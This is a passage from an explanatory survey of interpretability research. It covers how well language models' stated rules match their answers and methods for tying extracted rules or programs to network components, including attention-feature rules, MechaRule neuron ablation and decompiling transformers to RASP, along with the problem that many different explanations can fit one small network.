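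Stated rules and answers agree more closely when a model gives them together. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a rule and a solution to coloured-grid puzzles. The solution followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, but the rule was often not the intended one. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude gave the right answer, but its stated rule was to find the least common colours, sort them by their code numbers and take the second.

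When the puzzles were in text form, about 27% of o3's correct solutions came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. When the puzzles were images, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of them but solved only 29%. Accuracy alone would therefore overstate how well o3 found the rules in text puzzles and understate how well it found them in images.

Giving a model the rule helps, but the model can still fail to apply it. In *MatheMagic* (2025), most models did better with the rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule, and they failed mainly at inferring the rule. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B received a procedure for checking whether every number in a list is positive: go from left to right and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This improved its answers on short and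 medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew.

### Correcting a model with a learned table

You can use a rule to check the work of a model that doesn't reliably follow it. *Reason Popper-ly* does this for stories about families. Chen and Ma first had language models write out solutions to short stories. They extracted every step that combined two relations, such as "a mother's sister is an aunt". They gave Popper the steps from correct solutions as positive examples and those from incorrect solutions as negative ones. Popper produced a table of combinations, and Chen and Ma checked it against a correct table and added any missing entries.

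When a model solves a new story, the system checks each step against the table. If a step is wrong, the system corrects it and has the model rewrite everything after it. The table below shows accuracy on stories that require 8 to 10 links. In the middle column, the model only extracts the facts, and a program combines them.

| Model | Model alone | Model extracts facts, program combines them | Model with corrected steps |
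|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 19.1% | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.4% | 42.2% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 33.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.9% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 69.5% | 75.1% |

On stories with two or three links, Claude and GPT-5.4 gained only about three points. Chen and Ma filled the gaps in the table themselves, so the gains show how much a correct table helps but not how much of it Popper had learned.

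Every correction is a case where the table and the model give different answers, so these gains don't show that the table captures how the models reason about families. Under Zhou's distinction, the table contains rules about the world, so it describes the task rather than the model.

The corrections reveal how the models' errors differ. Wrong combinations made up 43% to 49% of the three small models' errors, but only 4% of Claude's and 16% of GPT-5.4's. In more than three-quarters of Claude's errors and exactly three-quarters of GPT-5.4's, the model had failed to reverse a relation (for instance, to turn "Mildred is Gerald's daughter" into "Gerald is Mildred's father") before combining it. These much stronger models therefore erred most often on the converse, which Detkov and Thomson's models couldn't learn from training text.

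### People also do better with familiar words

People also reason better about familiar things, which could be a defense of the models. Pashby cites research that found this in both people and language models. Muggleton and colleagues' students understood logic programs better when the predicates were "father" and "mother" instead of q1 and q2, but that doesn't mean they couldn't follow a rule. Pashby's models had to answer at once, which is a hard way to test anyone on invented words. When the models had room to reason, they nearly closed the gap.

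I think this is a good reply to anyone who says that the models have no kinship rules. Pashby accepts that a model might be unreliable at translating "nuk" into "parent" but then always combine relations in the same way. Even so, the aunt clause isn't a faithful description of the model or the students, because renaming a predicate would never make the clause do worse.

The reply also doesn't cover the converse. Someone who learns that Dana's parent is Bram can infer that Bram's child is Dana without being taught it separately, however many brothers she has.

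A model that performs unevenly may be partly following a rule, but this claim can be tested only if it specifies which part. Pashby's figures for Qwen3.8-Max allow a rough attempt at specifying it. The model identified 64 of 66 great-aunts and great-uncles in ordinary words, but only 43 in invented words. On the group of relations that includes cousins, aunts and nephews, it did equally well in both versions. Occasional misreading of invented words would probably have caused trouble with cousins too, since they are also three links away. So a rule might describe the model's answers about cousins in either vocabulary, but its answers about great-aunts only in ordinary words. Testing the model on new families could show that this is wrong.

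To find out where the invented words cause trouble, Pashby proposes testing separately whether a model understands the definitions, can combine the relations and can produce the right English word. A model that failed only the first or last test might still be combining relations by the same rule every time.

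## Linking rules to a network's internal components

A rule can match all of a model's answers about cousins even if the model reaches those answers in some other way, just as two ancestor programs with different recursive clauses can produce the same list of ancestors. Several research groups have therefore tried to tie rules to particular parts of a network. Some derive the rules from a part's weights, while others change a part and see which answers change.

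### What makes an attention feature active

Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads that run in parallel. A head compares a query from the current position with the keys of that position and every earlier one. Its output is an average of the values at those positions, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turned this calculation into rules for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They used sparse autoencoders to split each head's input and output into features, then computed two scores from the weights:

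- attention score(q,k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k)
- value score(k) = (W_V d_k) · u

Here q is an input feature at the current position, k is one at an earlier position, and d_q and d_k are their directions. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the queries, keys and values, and u is the direction of the output feature being explained. A high attention score means the head attends from q to k, and a positive value score means that attending to k makes the output feature more active.

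A pair with two high scores gives a skip-gram rule. For example, one feature in the first layer has a value score of 0.139 for "If", and "then" has an attention score of 0.132 with "If". The feature should therefore be active at "then" whenever "If" came earlier. You can write this as a Horn clause:

- active(T) ← word(T,then), word(S,if), before(S,T)

A feature that responds to several such pairs gets a clause for each.

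An absence rule describes a word that suppresses the feature. Another feature is active at the "com" of a web address because "com" attends to the "://" before it. But if the address contains "twitter", "com" attends even more to that word, which has a slightly negative value score of −0.007. If "://" received all the attention, it would contribute its full value score of 0.119 to the feature. If "twitter" received 60% of the attention and "://" the rest, the total would be 0.4 × 0.119 − 0.6 × 0.007, or about 0.043 (assuming both input features have a strength of 1). The feature is therefore active for web addresses except those containing "twitter".

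No plain Horn clause can express that exception. Even an irrelevant word can weaken a feature by taking some of the attention, just as an irrelevant neighbour can in a graph network that averages over neighbours.

A counting rule depends on how often something appears. For example, one feature in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times. Rules with inequalities could express "at least three times", as they did for DRUM, but not "more opening brackets than closing ones", because one more closing bracket can make that false.

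Friedman and colleagues give differing figures for how common absence rules are. They report them for over a fourth of first-layer features in one place and over a third in another, and elsewhere they find a suppressing feature for most skip-gram features. Their appendix shows absence rules becoming more common in later layers. These figures come from the weights, but in real text the suppressing feature was present in only 5% to 25% of the examples that matched the skip-gram. Adding suppressing words to the start of a text did make the first-layer features less active.

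The researchers tested the skip-gram rules by sampling 100 features from each head and using the rules to predict whether each feature was active. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. The researchers present precision and recall as curves, without exact figures. Choosing rules by their measured effect on the feature worked fairly well, as did choosing them by the size of their scores. The first method gave higher recall with fewer rules but lower precision. In later layers, the rules fitted less well and each feature needed more of them.

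The precision is probably overstated, because the inactive examples were random pieces of text, few of which would contain a near miss such as a Twitter address. Conditions in later layers are also harder to read, because they refer to features built by earlier layers instead of to single words.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

A rule for an attention feature doesn't predict the model's answer. Arithmetic is convenient for seeking a connection between the two, since the right answers are known and there is an obvious recursive method to compare with: add the last digits, carry if necessary, and repeat.

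In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Much of the models' performance comes from a small share of the neurons in the layers that process each position separately. Each of these neurons responds to a pattern, such as a number ending in 0 or a result in a certain range, and raises the scores of some answers. For 47 + 30, one neuron might raise the scores of answers in the seventies and another those of answers ending in 7, so that together they favour 77 even though neither can compute the sum alone.

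If they are right, no short recursive program describes how these models do addition. A list of rules might, if it also showed how much each rule contributes, because the models sum these contributions much as DRUM does.

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, a system that looks for such rules automatically. It first records which problems a model gets right. A language model then suggests conditions that might separate successes from failures, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". Finally, a rule learner combines the useful conditions into if-then rules.

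MechaRule next looks for neurons that affect the network's answers. To test a neuron, it replaces the neuron's activation with an average value and checks which answers change. Testing neurons one at a time would take too long, so it starts with groups. If few answers change, it skips the group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and tests each half, until it reaches single neurons whose replacement changes about 20% or more of the answers, either where the rule applies or where it doesn't.

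Finally, MechaRule learns a separate rule for each neuron, predicting which answers will change when that neuron is removed. The table shows the results for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers below 300. A rule counts as accurate if its predictions have a correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual changes on problems held back for testing, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

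| Model | Problems answered correctly | Neurons found | With an accurate rule | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 21 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 195 |

Overall, 241 of the 485 neurons had an accurate rule. This count depends a lot on how the rules are selected and scored. When Sovrano and colleagues selected and scored them on all the problems together, the number of accurate rules fell from 114 to 41 for Qwen2-7B and rose from 115 to 224 for GPT-J.

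MechaRule was also run on a language-inference test, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The test is designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as overlapping words. On new examples, 23 of 29 rules were accurate for Qwen2-7B and 24 of 26 for Qwen2-1.5B. GPT-J got every question wrong. The Qwen2 shares are higher than those for arithmetic, but they exclude any neurons for which MechaRule found no rule.

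The group search is good at finding the strongest neurons. Checked against testing every arithmetic neuron separately, it found all 89 neurons whose removal spoiled at least half of the correct answers, either in cases where the rule applied or in cases where it didn't. It needed about 2% to 4% as many tests. However, it found only 24 of the 207 neurons whose removal corrected wrong answers.

It is less clear that these neurons are the heuristics in the bag. Removing one neuron in an early layer of Qwen2-7B left at most 3% of the tested answers correct, which would be surprising if that neuron were a heuristic for only one kind of sum. Nikankin and colleagues focused on late layers, whereas 42 of the 50 strongest neurons in Qwen2-7B were in two early ones. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that late neurons directly affect the scores of the answers, while early ones supply something the rest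 of the calculation needs.

The results also depend on the method of removal. Replacing activations with real values close to the average, instead of the average itself, reduced the number of Qwen2-7B neurons with any rule from 135 to 50. Each rule also describes when the model needs a neuron, not what the neuron computes, so even an exact rule can leave the neuron's function unknown.

### Networks that convert into programs

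Another approach is to build or simplify a network so that all of it can be read as a program. Much of this work uses RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. Its "select" operation chooses which positions attend to which, its "aggregate" operation combines the values at the chosen positions, and other operations work on each position separately.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under restrictions that let the trained network be converted into a Python program that does exactly the same thing. Each part of the network reads particular named variables and writes its result to a new one. The basic attention head copies a value from just one position, whereas an ordinary head mixes information from many. During training, these choices are represented by weights, as in DRUM, and the weights gradually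 concentrate until each part has a single choice.

One model in *Learning Transformer Programs* reads letters paired with numbers and has to recall which number followed a letter last time. The first layer copies the previous token to each position. The second looks for a number whose previous token was the current letter. You can read both steps in the code, which is the model itself, as in inductive logic programming (ILP).

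However, the sharpening can produce a program that is much less accurate than the network. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained such a network to add numbers. Partway through training, when the choices were still soft, the network got 90.5% of the answers completely right, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.2%.

Lee and colleagues also found an error that an ordinary test had missed. One program had to output how often each value in a list occurs. It was correct on every sampled test case, but when a list contained seven 4s, it output six. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but "seven" wasn't on its list of possible answers because no training example had required it. They then trained five new models on examples with larger counts, and all five were correct on every one of the 335,922 possible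 inputs of up to seven values drawn from six symbols.

Another program, which had to list values from most to least frequent, was much harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. It had correctly counted four 4s, but it chose the second value by adding up weighted scores from many variables. Before the program added this count, 3 led 4 by 15.89 to 15.80. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so 4 won. Lee and colleagues could explain this mistake but not the program's general method, which shows that a table of weights at the end of a program can hide its rule even when all the code is readable.

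Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recount in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* that Michaud and colleagues (2024) started with ordinary recurrent networks trained on algorithmic tasks. Michaud's team converted each network into a finite state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input, and then searched for simple formulas that would turn the machine into Python code. They left transformers and larger networks for later work.

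In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate an entire small transformer into a program. The translation is exact as long as a linear calculation can stand in for layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations. The program can be very long. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it would have 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then remove every part that barely affects the answers, which leaves three lines that count the characters, use the counts as scores, and choose the highest.

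The exact program is too long to read. The short program is readable, and it counts as a success if it gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of a sample of inputs. It has therefore been checked only for fidelity to the model's answers.

Whether the method could extract a short program depended on whether a model trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens could also handle inputs of up to 150. The method extracted short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a model could do this, and for nine of the 14 tasks based on formal languages, which are sets of strings with exact rules. It extracted none for the six tasks on which the models failed at longer inputs. A model that counts neighbours instead of following links may have no short program to find. A failed extraction is therefore useful evidence that no such program exists, though the method can also miss one that does.

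The programs that Huang and colleagues found often count things, as attention features do. A program for nested brackets, for example, allows a closing bracket only if more brackets have been opened than closed. Models with different random starting weights can give different programs for the same task, though these are often similar.

Hayes and colleagues applied the idea to attention heads in larger language models, including one with 3 billion parameters. They showed another language model examples of where a head attends, had it write Python programs that predict the attention, and replaced the heads' attention with the programs' predictions. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads this way did not significantly reduce performance on question-answering tests.

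Many of the replaced heads may not matter much. In two of the models, deleting heads did almost as little harm to test scores as replacing them with programs, until the researchers had removed a third to a half of them. The best program for a head was usually one written for a different head (95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama). The programs predict only which positions a head attends to, while the original network still determines what the head copies from them.

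### Many explanations of one small network

A rule tied to a network's components has passed a harder test than a rule that only matches its answers, but more than one explanation may pass that test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try every possibility.

One network had two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of three neurons. It had learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is 1. A network can compute this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it can check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either.

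The researchers tested the two usual ways of finding out which method a network uses. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives all the right answers when you delete everything else, and work out what each neuron in it does. They found 85 such circuits. On average, each could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

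The second way is to start with a method and look for its steps in the network. For a step such as "both inputs are 1", you find neurons that seem to represent it, change their activations, and check whether the output changes as the method predicts. This resembles the activation swaps used on the tree-climbing transformer. Méloux and colleagues tried two methods, and both passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 different places in the network.

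These totals somewhat overstate the problem, because the researchers count the same method in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. That difference might not matter to someone who only wants to know the method. But two different methods also passed the same test, so passing it doesn't identify the method.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

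### Does it matter?

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that it doesn't matter if several explanations fit a network, as long as the one you have lets you predict and control it. This is reasonable for some purposes. If you want to know whether removing a neuron will make the network get a sum wrong, a MechaRule rule that predicts this accurately is good enough, even if a different rule would do equally well. But two explanations that match on every test so far may give different predictions on the next one, as the grandparent and recursive programs did for Ann and Dee.

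*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up from the same research unit, accepts the practical view but asks researchers to say in advance which questions an explanation should answer, and to report all the explanations if several answer them equally well. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Some interpretability methods similarly find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks for comparison. For the attention rules, you could extract skip-grams from a randomised GPT-2 and see whether they fit its features equally well.

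Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. This helps, but in ILP several smallest programs can fit the same examples. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case where the two smallest explanations are mirror images of each other, so no preference for simplicity can favor one over the other.

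Suppose a transformer has two separate ways of finding ancestors, one that adds a generation at a time and one that joins longer chains. If you keep either one and delete the rest of the network, the answers stay right. If you remove either one from the full network, the answers also stay right, so you might wrongly conclude that neither matters. A better response is to test the network on harder questions.

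*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a criterion called completeness that would expose this. Removing any part of a proposed circuit should have about the same effect on the circuit alone as on the whole model. If the circuit contains only the first method, removing a crucial neuron breaks the circuit but not the model, which still has the second. Including both methods makes the circuit larger, so a circuit can't always be both complete and small.

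Another objection is that results from tiny logic networks may reveal little about language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models but say that someone would have to show why. They did find 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. In language models, the usual problem is instead that perfect circuits are hard to find. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

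*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible choices of method and found that they weren't functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore can't assume that two circuits published by careful teams for the same behaviour in the same model are just different descriptions of the same thing, because the circuits could function differently.
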